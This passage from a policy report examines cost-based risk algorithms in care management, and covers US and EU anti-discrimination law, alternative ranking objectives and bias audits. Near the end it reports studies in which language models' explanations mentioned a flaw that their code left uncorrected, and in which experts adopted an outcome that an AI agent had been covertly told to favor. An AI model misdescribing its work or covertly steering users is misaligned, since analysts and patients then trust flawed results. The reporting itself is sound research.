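Genetic discrimination laws can miss a risk that a model infers from other data, and racial discrimination laws can similarly miss a model that omits race. One test case is a hospital that fills its care management program by predicted spending, using a model like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The model's inputs include age, sex, diagnoses and past costs, but not race or income. Black patients and poor patients rank too low because they receive less care for the same illnesses.

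US civil rights law protects these patients less than it did in 2024, and it does not treat poverty as a protected trait. Newer rules on insurance and AI apply to some similar models, but few would require the hospital to change what its model predicts.

### Intent and effect

A hospital discriminates intentionally if it ranks patients lower because of their race. It can do this even with a model that omits race, since someone could choose another input to push Black patients down the list. But a patient must prove more than that the hospital knew its ranking hurt Black patients. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that officials chose a rule because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. Developers have ordinary business reasons for predicting spending, so a patient in the test case would almost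 certainly fail to prove intent.

Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. Courts usually decide such cases in three steps, and the study of the commercial algorithm offers evidence for each. First, the complainant must show that the rule disproportionately harms one group. In the study, Black patients at the program's cut-off were sicker than White patients at the same cut-off. Second, the hospital can defend the rule as a way to reach a legitimate goal, such as preventing expensive crises. Third, the hospital still loses if another rule would serve that goal about as well and do less harm. The study's alternative model, which predicted avoidable cost, met both conditions. On this evidence, the complaint would be strong.

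### Federal enforcement since 2025

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. For more than 50 years, federal regulations under Title VI also banned methods that had a discriminatory effect. After the Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals have no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, patients depended on federal agencies to enforce that ban.

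The agencies have given up that power. An executive order in 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its ban on discriminatory effects that December. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect and without asking for public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether someone discriminated on purpose. The difference in illness at the cut-off could therefore support a complaint about the test case, but it would not be enough on its own.

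The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) called the immediate effect of the Justice Department's repeal "more academic than practical" because the department had already stopped pursuing such cases. It added that the department must now prove intent even when it accuses an organization of using proxies for race. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that the repeal is inconsistent with the attorney general's July 2025 advice that organizations receiving federal money evaluate the racial impact of their neutral criteria. A hospital that followed this advice could find a disparity that the department no longer treats as a violation in itself.

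### Section 1557 and decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. It binds hospitals, doctors and health insurers, as well as HHS's own programs and the insurance Marketplaces. A software company has to comply only if it is one of these itself. A hospital is responsible for how it uses a tool even if another company built it.

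HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools" in 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from a paper triage flowchart to an AI model, and includes prior authorization tools. A care management ranking very probably counts, because HHS lists risk assessment and eligibility tools among its examples. Scheduling software unrelated to clinical decisions doesn't count, so the regulation would probably not reach a clinic that double-books patients who often miss appointments.

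The regulation forbids a hospital to discriminate by using such a tool. The hospital must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Whether its efforts are reasonable depends on its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. HHS expects more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice. HHS prescribes no particular remedy, but gives the example of a hospital that replaces a kidney function equation that adjusts for race with the version that doesn't.

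That example is a clear case because race appears in the equation. HHS decided not to make hospitals identify every tool that measures protected traits only indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures. Hospitals might therefore not have to identify a model that used only past costs.

The model in the test case, however, uses age and sex as inputs, and both are protected traits. Under the regulation's wording, this is enough to trigger the duty to identify the model. The hospital must then address the risk of discrimination from the model's use, and the text doesn't limit this to discrimination by age or sex. The hospital might therefore have to address a racial bias because its model includes age. HHS could read the rule more narrowly, since it also wrote that the effort required may vary with the input, and that a tool with a sound clinical reason to use age may need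 little. A developer could also remove age and sex from the inputs, which would avoid the trigger without changing the label that causes the bias.

The general ban on discrimination applies even to a tool that doesn't use protected traits as inputs. HHS stated that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination, and that a hospital that should know a tool could discriminate should consult public sources or question the developer. It named medical journals as one such source. HHS also cited commenters' concerns about algorithms that underrepresent Black patients because they use past spending to predict need, so a hospital could hardly claim today that it had no warning of this problem.

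It is less clear that an unintended racial gap violates the general ban. Section 1557 borrows its protected traits and enforcement methods from Title VI and three other statutes. LeadingAge notes that the July 2026 repeal is limited to Title VI, but HHS could argue that Section 1557 goes no further than Title VI on race. The term "proxy discrimination" also fits the test case awkwardly, because the bias comes mainly from the label, not from an input that stands in for race, and many White patients have low costs too.

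In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi ruled in Tennessee v. Kennedy that parts of the 2024 rule were void to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. But HHS (2026) announced in June that the other provisions "remain in force" and that it would continue to enforce the protections for race, national origin, age and disability. Hospitals have had to comply with the duties to identify and mitigate since May 2025.

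Patients may never learn they have grounds for a complaint, because HHS declined to make hospitals disclose their tools to patients. HHS can also open reviews without a complaint. When it investigated state triage plans during the pandemic, six states revised theirs.

### Coverage decisions

Suppose a Medicare Advantage insurer uses past spending to predict how much home nursing a patient needs, and refuses any request above that amount. Under a 2023 regulation, the insurer must decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances, and it may not rely on an algorithm that does not account for them. A health care professional must review every denial based on medical necessity. A poor patient can invoke this rule without belonging to a protected group or proving that the insurer treats others differently.

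The rule applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't require an insurer to check whether it refuses poor or Black patients more often. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the Trump administration did not finalize a 2024 proposal on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' use of AI. The rule also doesn't protect patients in the original test case, because a hospital that ranks people for extra nursing is not deciding what their insurance covers.

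Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But some states have acted, and Digital Health Insights counts nine with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. The table lists example requirements from KFF and describes how each would affect a tool that underestimates poor patients' needs.

| Requirement | Example | Likely effect on the tool |
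|---|---|---|
| Only a clinician may deny care on medical grounds | Illinois | The clinician may correct the estimate or simply accept it |
| Decisions must reflect the patient's own clinical history | Alabama | Little help if the patient's record is thin |
| Insurers must disclose that they use AI | Utah | Patients learn that a tool exists, but not whom it disadvantages |
| Insurers must periodically review accuracy | California | The review misses the bias if it compares predicted with actual spending |
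| Regulators may inspect the tool | Texas | An inspector could find out which label the developer chose |
| The tool may not discriminate directly or indirectly | Washington | The law might cover an unintended racial gap |

At least 25 states have also issued guidance based on a 2023 bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing discrimination law applies to AI in pricing and claims, and that regulators may ask how an insurer tested a model.

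Most workers with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, exempts those plans from most state insurance law and would probably override these state rules on AI in claims review. ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but KFF notes that no guidance explains what this means when an insurer uses AI.

The remaining state laws are under threat from the Trump administration, which wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers cumbersome. A December 2025 executive order also set up a task force to challenge some of those laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself.

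### Colorado's insurance law and AI law

Colorado has gone further than most states in judging insurers by outcomes. Its Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, covers external consumer data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership, and models that use these data. An insurer breaks the law if its use of them produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a racial or other protected group, and that outcome exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including its costs. The state applied its detailed rules to life insurers first and extended them to health insurers in October 2025.

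The law would still not cover the test case. It applies to insurers but not hospitals, and a model built only on an insurer's own claims records probably uses no external data. An insurer could also defend a model by arguing that it predicts costs accurately, which the biased commercial algorithm did.

Colorado's general AI law, as passed in 2024, would have required companies to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before the original took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law drops both duties. It applies from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI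 could delay it.

Under the new law, a company must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. Hospitals and health insurers are exempt from most of this because federal health privacy law already covers them. They only have to give patients a general notice about their use of such technology and explain decisions on financial assistance.

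Even without the exemption, the right to correct data would not help the hotel cleaner who ranked too low for extra care, because her low spending is a correct record of what her insurer paid. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also does not require companies to correct predictions or scores.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on whole categories of use. Its high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). Developers of these systems will have to look for biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Ceccon and colleagues object that the rules leave companies to work out how to do this.

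These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets more organizations process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. These include companies that use a high-risk system built by someone else. An insurer that buys a pricing model could therefore use data on ethnicity to compare the model's results across ethnic groups.

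The high-risk list's item on insurance pricing doesn't fit the test case well. If an insurer set premiums with the hospital's model, patients who get too little care would have low predicted costs and might pay less. The harm comes when a hospital takes the same low prediction to mean low need. Another item covers public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential services, including health care. It might apply to a public hospital's ranking but not a private hospital's.

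### Why poor patients have weaker claims

Neither Section 1557 nor Colorado's external-data law lists poverty or income among its protected traits. If the cleaner is Black, she can at least argue that the ranking discriminates by race, but a White colleague with the same illnesses, bus journey and unpaid hours off work can't, although the model ranks both women equally low. A disability claim probably wouldn't help either of them, because the retired man who got a place has the same three diseases, so the model is not ranking people low because they are ill.

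European law, as written, is broader. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and genetic features. Because the AI Act's duties cover biases that harm fundamental rights, a regulator could argue that developers must look for bias against poor people. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and national governments, and the AI Act's duties don't yet apply.

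Banning discrimination by income as broadly as discrimination by race would require many exceptions, because hospitals need to consider income when they offer discounts and almost any price is harder on the poor. The Medicare Advantage rule avoids this problem because it protects anyone whose circumstances the algorithm ignores. A narrower law could do the same for programs that are supposed to serve patients in need.

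### Should the law regulate inputs or outcomes?

A law on inputs is easy to follow, because a hospital can check the list of variables before it buys a model. But Ceccon and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a law addresses the wrong problem, since removing protected traits helped little, while corrupted labels did serious harm. In the test case, too, the list of inputs does not reveal that the label is a poor measure of need.

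Supporters of outcome rules also point out that intent is hard to prove. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* argues that without disparate-impact rules, discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify and remedy. Intent is especially hard to prove with a purchased model, because the hospital may not know why the developer chose the label.

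Opponents reply that outcome rules push organizations toward racial quotas. Paula Stannard, director of HHS's civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The U.S. Department of Education objects that under the old rules, demographic data alone could establish a violation. HHS also considers such liability constitutionally doubtful and costly for organizations that must comply.

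The commercial algorithm is a poor example of the danger they describe, because changing its label removed most of the racial gap in illness without adding race to the model. Under the usual three-step test for disparate impact, a hospital could also have justified a disparity that it had no reasonable way to avoid.

The objection is stronger against remedies that do use race, such as scheduling software that minimizes the wait of whichever racial group waits longest. A clinic that adopted it might face a claim of intentional discrimination. HHS's July repeal also removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

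An outcome rule also has to specify the outcome carefully. The biased algorithm would have passed a rule that only counted the Black patients above the cut-off, or one that required equally accurate cost predictions for both groups. A law could instead require hospitals to compare how sick Black and White patients with the same score are, using a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending. Hospitals would then have to adopt a different label if one would serve the program's purpose about as well with less harm. Regulators could make the same comparison between patients from rich and poor neighborhoods, which would protect both the cleaner and her White colleague.

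## Which objectives protect high-risk patients?

A hospital that stops ranking patients by predicted cost needs another objective. Ideally, it would give places in a care management program to the patients who would gain most, but nobody can observe that gain directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain that developers chose cost because they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and that the patients with the greatest costs had the greatest needs. Unequal access to care makes cost an unreliable measure of need. Need can also be an unreliable measure of benefit, because some very sick patients have problems that a nurse's calls can't solve.

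The alternatives to cost differ in what they predict and in whom they overlook.

| Objective | What the algorithm predicts | Data it needs | Whom it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measure of need | How ill a patient will be | Diagnoses, blood tests or health surveys | People whose illness nobody has recorded |
| Avoidable acute events | Emergencies that earlier care might prevent | Insurance claims or hospital admission notices | People who stay away from hospitals or decline slowly |
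| Index of several labels | Several problems, such as hospital stays and missed care | Data for every label | People whom every label misses |
| Predicted benefit | How much the program would improve a patient's outcome | Outcomes of similar patients with and without the program | The sickest patients, and anyone whose gains the outcome doesn't count |
| Benefit with a floor or weight | The same, with protection for a chosen group | The same, plus each patient's group | Groups that nobody chose to protect |

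### Measuring need directly

Counting active chronic conditions is the simplest replacement for cost, since the diagnoses are already in the claims data. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, this label nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked group. But a diagnosis requires a visit, often a test, and a doctor who records the result. People who struggle to see a doctor can therefore look healthier than they are, a milder form of the fault that made cost a bad label.

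Mhasawade and colleagues used causal diagrams to work out what an imperfect measure can reveal about need. Let N be a patient's need, G the patient's group, and M a measure that results from need, such as a blood test. They call M unbiased if

M ⊥ G | N

which means that among people with the same need, the measure doesn't depend on the group. Spending fails this condition. A kidney function test comes closer, because the result doesn't depend on whether the patient owns a car, although having the test at all might.

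Suppose a hospital compares two groups of patients who have the same risk score. If an unbiased test gives different results for the two groups, their needs also differ, but their needs may still differ when the results match, because a noisy test can hide the gap. For a cause of need, such as going without insulin, the logic is reversed. Equal rates imply equal need, but only if group membership affects need through missed insulin alone, which is seldom plausible.

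No calculation can show which measures of need are unbiased, because need itself is not recorded. A blood test and a survey about unmet needs are more informative together than two counts of diagnoses from the same claims, because the test and the survey are likely to be wrong for different reasons.

### Predicting avoidable emergencies

Emergencies are the main thing care management prevents, and they are recorded even when a patient has no regular doctor. But it is hard to tell which emergencies are avoidable, and many programs predict all hospital admissions instead.

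*On the Impact of Predictive Analytics–Driven Disease Management Interventions* (2022) evaluated a program of this kind for Medicare Advantage members with heart failure. The insurer predicted which members were likely to be hospitalized within six months, and nurses phoned those with the highest scores. The researchers matched 1,592 of them to members of similar age and current illness who received the same outreach but had lower scores. In the following year, the high-scoring members were about four percentage points less likely than their matches to visit an emergency department. Among similar members who received no outreach, those with high scores did worse than those with low scores, so the prediction seems to have identified people the program could help.

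Total spending did not fall significantly, though, and neither did emergency visits. The researchers concluded that outreach can stabilize someone whose health is about to get worse but does little for people with persistently high needs. One of the three researchers worked for an insurer. The comparison with members who received no outreach is also rough, because those members had much lower spending and were probably healthier.

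The hotel cleaner may not rank high on this objective either. Her kidneys could deteriorate for years before she has an emergency, and she might avoid the hospital even then because of the bill.

### Combining several labels

A developer can combine labels so that one makes up for what another misses. Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer tested an index of predicted health and predicted cost, which cut the racial gap in illness by 84%. California has since built a more ambitious system for Medi-Cal, its Medicaid program. From January 1, 2027, Medi-Cal health plans must use the system's risk tiers to decide whom to contact first, according to the state health department's *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (DHCS, 2026).

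DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes five models for adults. Two predict adverse events, such as death, unplanned hospital admission or a drug overdose. Two predict missed care, such as having no primary care visit after a hospital stay. The fifth predicts unstable housing. A member counts as high-risk if any one of the five scores passes its cut-off, so a low score for hospital use can't cancel out a high score for missed care, as it could in a weighted average.

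Unusually, the missed-care models treat low use of services as a warning sign. One of their labels covers people with diabetes or high blood pressure whose medication supply covers less than 80% of the year. If the cleaner were in Medi-Cal, rationing her medication could raise her priority instead of lowering it. When DHCS applied the system to data from January 2023, it flagged 629,247 adults whom existing rules would not have marked as high-risk.

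The state's models will still miss some people. The state has no Medicare claims for the 17% of adults who are also in Medicare, so it left them out of the missed-care models. Unstable housing is the only social label, so isolation and lack of transport are left out. Another label covers adults who have had no claims for two years and then none in the following year. This label includes both people who are going without care and people who are well, so some outreach will go to members who don't need it.

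### Ranking by predicted benefit

Need, emergencies and missed care all describe how badly things may go for a patient. Predicted benefit is instead the difference that the program would make. With Y(0) and Y(1) now counting a patient's crises without and with the program, it is

b(X) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

With K places, and Zᵢ equal to 1 if patient i gets one and 0 otherwise, the objective is to

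maximize Σᵢ Zᵢ b(Xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Zᵢ ≤ K

When every place costs the same, the solution is to admit the K patients with the largest predicted benefits, leaving out anyone the program would not help.

This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by risk. Suppose a program halves every patient's odds of going into hospital. A 10% risk drops to about 5%, a 50% risk to 33%, and a 90% risk to 82%. The patient at 50% risk sees a drop of 17 percentage points, about twice that of the patient at 90%. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) found a similar pattern in a real program, which had its largest effect on patients at low to moderate risk.

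A hospital that ranked patients by benefit from that program would pass over many of its sickest patients. The paper suggests offering a more intensive or different version to patients who would gain little. A low predicted benefit applies only to this program, and another kind of help might do much more for the patient.

Benefit is also harder to predict than risk, because no patient's record shows the outcome both with and without the program. The developer has to compare patients who were in the program with similar patients who weren't, ideally from a randomized trial. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) warns that models estimating a separate effect for each type of patient can exaggerate the differences and direct treatment to the wrong people. In one of its applications, outside medicine, a simple model that combined baseline risk with a single treatment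 effect did better than a causal forest, a popular machine learning method for estimating separate effects.

*Learning Who Benefits Most* (Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that ranks pairs of patients and services, such as remote monitoring for one patient and a case manager for another. Its objective is the total predicted benefit of the pairs that the hospital has the resources to provide. The system records each patient's level of need separately, so a patient who misses out because a service is full is still recorded as needing help. If there are too few comparable past patients, it makes no recommendation and refers the case to a professional. The researchers have tested it only with simulated treatments and outcomes, partly using records from an Italian health authority, so its effect on patients is unknown.

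### The Washington State study

A Medicaid program in Washington State compared benefit ranking with risk ranking in practice. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,266 patients at Providence health system clinics. A company called Waymark provided the care management. Its staff contacted patients, sorted out refused prescriptions, and helped with transport, food and housing.

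From May to August 2024, all the clinics ranked patients by their predicted chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One cluster of clinics, with 4,694 patients, then switched to ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce such visits. The other cluster, with 4,572 patients, kept the risk ranking. The staff who contacted patients didn't know which method had produced their lists.

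Between September and December, patients in the benefit-ranked clinics had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months (95% confidence interval 72 to 113) than the 187.5 expected from the trend in the other clinics, a reduction of about half.

The top thirds of the benefit and risk rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Two doctors who reviewed them found that patients ranked higher by benefit had newer illnesses and fewer other conditions, but more missed medication, refused prescriptions and new social problems. Patients ranked higher by risk had several chronic conditions and many past hospital visits. The cleaner fits the first description well, but she might never have reached the list, because both clusters considered only the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of an acute visit.

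Sheth and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect by race. The estimated reduction was 64.7 visits for Black patients, 82.4 for Hispanic patients and 106.1 for White patients. The margins of error are wide, so the effects could be equal, but the effect could also be much smaller for Black patients.

Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch methods, based partly on which were ready and had enough past data, rather than assigning them at random. Before matching, 18.5% of patients in the benefit-ranked clinics were Black, compared with 8.9% in the others. The researchers adjusted for such differences and compared trends instead of levels. They also found no significant change among lower-risk patients whom the program didn't contact, which makes a general improvement at the switching clinics less likely.

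Even so, the program alone can't easily explain the main result. Only 31% of the patients had any completed contact with it, and the two clusters had similar contact rates. If the whole effect came through those patients, they would have to have had about 300 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months (92.4 divided by 0.31). The study's estimate for them was 208.4 fewer. Some of the reduction therefore seems to come from something other than care management, perhaps a difference between the clinics that the adjustments missed.

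Four of the five researchers are Waymark employees with stock options. The company earns its income from health plans' savings when patients have fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, and it could also profit from the algorithm. A randomized trial by researchers with no stake in the company would be much more convincing, although these ties don't make the findings wrong.

The outcome is a further problem, because acute visits are still a measure of use. A visit can disappear because a patient got better care or because she couldn't get to the hospital, and the study did not measure health directly. Since nobody can have fewer than zero visits, the predicted benefit is also limited by the visits a patient would otherwise make:

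b(X) ≤ E[Y(0) | X]

A patient who would make one emergency visit every five years can have a benefit of at most 0.2 avoided visits a year, even if the program would save her kidneys. If a nurse persuades her to seek urgent care that she used to avoid, her benefit on this measure could be negative. Predicted benefit therefore has the same label problem as predicted risk. A hospital could reduce this problem by defining benefit as better blood sugar control or fewer days of illness, but it would need to collect those data from patients who rarely visit.

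### A floor for the worst-off group

Ranking patients accurately by how much they would benefit from a program can still leave a whole group with no places. In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 places. Group A has good access to care. With the program, 60 of its members would each avoid 0.6 crises a year, and another 60 would each avoid 0.5. Group B is sicker and has poor access to care. Forty of its members would each avoid 0.4 crises a year, and 60 would each avoid 0.2, because the program can't fix their housing.

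Maximizing total benefit gives every place to group A. To prevent this, the hospital can add a floor F, the least benefit that it will accept for group B:

maximize Σᵢ Zᵢ b(Xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Zᵢ ≤ K and Σ_{i in B} Zᵢ b(Xᵢ) ≥ F

| Floor for B (crises avoided) | Places for A | Places for B | Crises avoided in A | Crises avoided in B | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 56 |
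| 8 | 80 | 20 | 46 | 8 | 54 |
| 16 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 44 |

A floor of 16 lowers the total number of crises prevented by only four. Raising the floor from 16 to 20 lowers the total by another eight, because it takes places from people who would have gained the most and gives them to people who gain little.

The hospital could instead count each crisis avoided in group B more heavily:

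maximize Σᵢ Zᵢ w(Gᵢ) b(Xᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Zᵢ ≤ K

where w(Gᵢ) is the weight for patient i's group. If A has a weight of 1, any weight for B between 1.25 and 3 gives B 40 places. Below 1.25 it gets none, and above 3 it gets all 100. A weight states openly how much more a benefit to the worse-off group counts, but the resulting allocation can change abruptly. A floor guarantees the result without saying how much the hospital would sacrifice for it. The overbooking remedy described earlier is an extreme form of weighting, since only the waiting time of the worst-off group counts.

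More places would also help. With 160, group B would get 40 even without a floor. Liu and colleagues point out that adding resources may serve a program's goals better than reallocating existing ones.

California faced this trade-off when it chose the cut-offs for its five adult models. It wanted to flag about 10% of Medi-Cal members, and it measured recall, the share of people the system had flagged among those who later had one of the predicted problems. The cut-offs that maximized total recall caught 23.3% of these adults overall, but only 16% of Spanish speakers and 15% of Asian members. The state instead chose cut-offs that gave each of the five models about the same recall. These caught 22.6% overall and brought almost every group up to its benchmark of at least 80% of the state average.

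The more even version may sacrifice less performance than that 0.7-point difference suggests. The published figures imply that it flagged about 6% fewer adults, and a slightly larger share of those it flagged went on to have a problem. Much of the gain for Spanish-speaking and Asian members came from flagging more people for missed care, which accounts for more of their risk. Choosing better labels can therefore reduce the performance lost by setting a floor.

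New Medi-Cal members fell below the benchmark under all three sets of cut-offs the state compared, probably because they had little history in the data. The state accepted this as a limitation. It also had no recorded race for 12% of adults, and a hospital can't check whether a racial group meets a floor without knowing which patients belong to it. Defining the floor by neighborhood poverty would avoid the missing data and the legal risk of using race, but it would miss poor people in richer areas. California's benchmark also covers only who gets flagged, so a group could meet it and still receive less help.

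### Who should choose the objective?

Analysts now often ask language models to write prediction code. If the request doesn't specify which outcome to predict, the model selects one. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks in health care, child welfare and employment. The health task was to predict patients' costs to help a hospital choose whom to enroll in care management. A sound answer had to correct for decision dependency, for example by training only on patients who had not enrolled.

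When the models were given only a general description of the task and the data, none of the 180 health responses from the six older models did this, and three of the 150 from the five newest models did (2%). In another 40% of the newest models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't correct it. An analyst who read only the explanation might have assumed the code was sound.

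Guidance made a large difference. When the request explained in plain language how enrollment affects later costs, 99% of the newest models' health responses used a suitable method, compared with 57% of the older models'. When the request specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate was 99% to 100% in all three fields.

The 2% result is better evidence of how language models set up a problem than of harm to patients, because so few patients in this dataset were enrolled that the correction would hardly have changed most predictions. The experiment also didn't test whether the models would question the label. Every request named cost as the outcome, so a response could handle decision dependency perfectly and still rank the cleaner too low. A correct answer also didn't predict who would benefit from the program, because it estimated only what would happen without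 it.

Experts may not notice when a language model has chosen an objective for them. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor. If hospital analysts behave similarly, a model's default could become the hospital's objective without anyone deciding that it should.

Language models can write the code once someone has specified the objective, but no dataset shows how many crises in group A a hospital should accept to prevent one in group B. The people responsible for the program have to make and record that decision before anyone starts coding, ideally with patients from the groups most likely to be overlooked. They also need to decide which outcome counts as a benefit, because a vendor that earns money from fewer hospital visits has an obvious reason to choose that measure.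 California's process is a useful model. Officials, researchers, health plans and clinicians agreed in advance on how to judge the options, and the state published how each option would have affected different groups.

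## Do audits and human reviewers catch the problem?

A hospital can detect a poor objective in a tool it already uses, but only by comparing the tool's scores with a measure of need other than the label the tool was trained to predict. Many hospitals say they test their models for bias, but the published surveys don't show whether those tests include this comparison. Human reviewers are a weak substitute because they tend to follow biased recommendations and rarely see the patients a ranking leaves out.

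### How to audit an objective

In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues set out a procedure that starts with a list of every algorithm the organization uses. For each one, the auditor writes down the ideal target and the actual target. The actual target can be hard to identify. In one example, a team leader describes a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts a year's medical spending.

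The ideal target depends on the decision. At one academic medical center, researchers examined an emergency triage scale that relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they wouldn't want to miss, and the team looked for those conditions in the patients' records. The scale caught them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The team focused on missed emergencies because a quick first assessment uses few resources, so false alarms do less harm. In a care management program, by contrast, a false alarm takes a place from someone who needs it.

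The auditor then chooses which groups to compare, for example by race, language or distance from a clinic, and measures how sick each group is at the same score. The earlier example shows why the measure matters. Groups A and B have the same needs, but B's members get less care, and the hospital admits everyone with predicted spending of at least $8,000.

| Check | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
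| Actual spending of patients with a score of $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Need of patients with a score of $6,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest need among patients admitted | 4 | 6 |

An auditor would find the problem in the second row but not the first, because any model that is calibrated within each group passes the first row's check, however sick the patients are.

The auditor repeats the comparison at the decision cut-off, where a difference in scores changes who gets care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest comparing the average need of everyone above the cut-off. That average can mislead, because a group with more extremely sick members will have a higher average even under a fair ranking. Comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off avoids this problem.

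Checking how well the model ranks patients within each group isn't enough either. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose measuring how often a model correctly ranks a person from one group against a person from another. They designed it for outcomes such as time until death, but the same idea works for need. In the example, the model ranks everyone correctly within A and within B. But when it compares a patient from A with a patient from B, the sicker patient always gets the higher score if they are from A, and only 43% of the time if they are from B.

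If the audit finds a gap, Obermeyer and colleagues would first retrain the model on a label closer to the ideal target. If no suitable label exists, the hospital may have to collect new data. A hospital that can't fix the tool should suspend or abandon it. It could also restrict the tool's use, for instance by keeping a cost model for budgeting but no longer using it to choose patients.

### What counts as a measure of need?

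*RISED*, the 2026 framework for evaluating systems before use, sets three conditions for a valid measure of need. The measure must not depend on the label or the data used to construct it. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the model's input data. For a model that predicts cost, spending fails all three conditions. A count of diagnoses fails the last if it comes from claims the model already uses. A blood test that the model doesn't use could pass.

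Triage levels are among the framework's examples of valid measures, but the triage scale in the emergency department study worked less well for Black patients. A measure can therefore appear to meet the framework's conditions and still be biased, which is another reason to use several measures.

*RISED* tests whether patients with higher model scores tend to have greater need, and requires a rank correlation of at least 0.70. On 2,000 synthetic patients, a model passed with a correlation of 0.732 when the measure of need was the label, but would have failed with 0.599 when it was a standard index of serious illnesses. On real hospital records of patients with diabetes, the correlation was 0.149 with the label but 0.762 with the number of inpatient stays, which was one of the model's inputs. An auditor who measured need by the label or by one of the model's inputs could therefore pass a model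 that should fail.

Because the result depends so heavily on the measure, this test can never block a tool under the framework. If the result is poor, the hospital only has to find a better measure. That is sensible when the available measures are weak, but a tool could pass every binding test, including those for accuracy in each group, while ranking patients by the wrong outcome. A hospital with a good independent measure would do better to treat the result as binding.

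### Small groups and rare variants

Audits become less informative as groups get smaller. If a proportion p of n patients have some outcome, such as an emergency that the tool failed to predict, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 10%, the margin is about 4 percentage points with 200 patients and 8 with 50. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. The formula is also unreliable when only a few people have the outcome. If five of 50 patients have it, a more exact method gives a range of about 3% to 22% for the true rate.

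Hospitals can usually identify very few carriers of a rare variant. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients, one in 500 carries a particular variant, and one in five carriers has had a genetic test. The hospital can identify only 20 carriers, so a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. *RISED* reports results for groups of fewer than 30 but doesn't count them toward passing or failing. A tool could therefore pass without anyone knowing whether it works for carriers.

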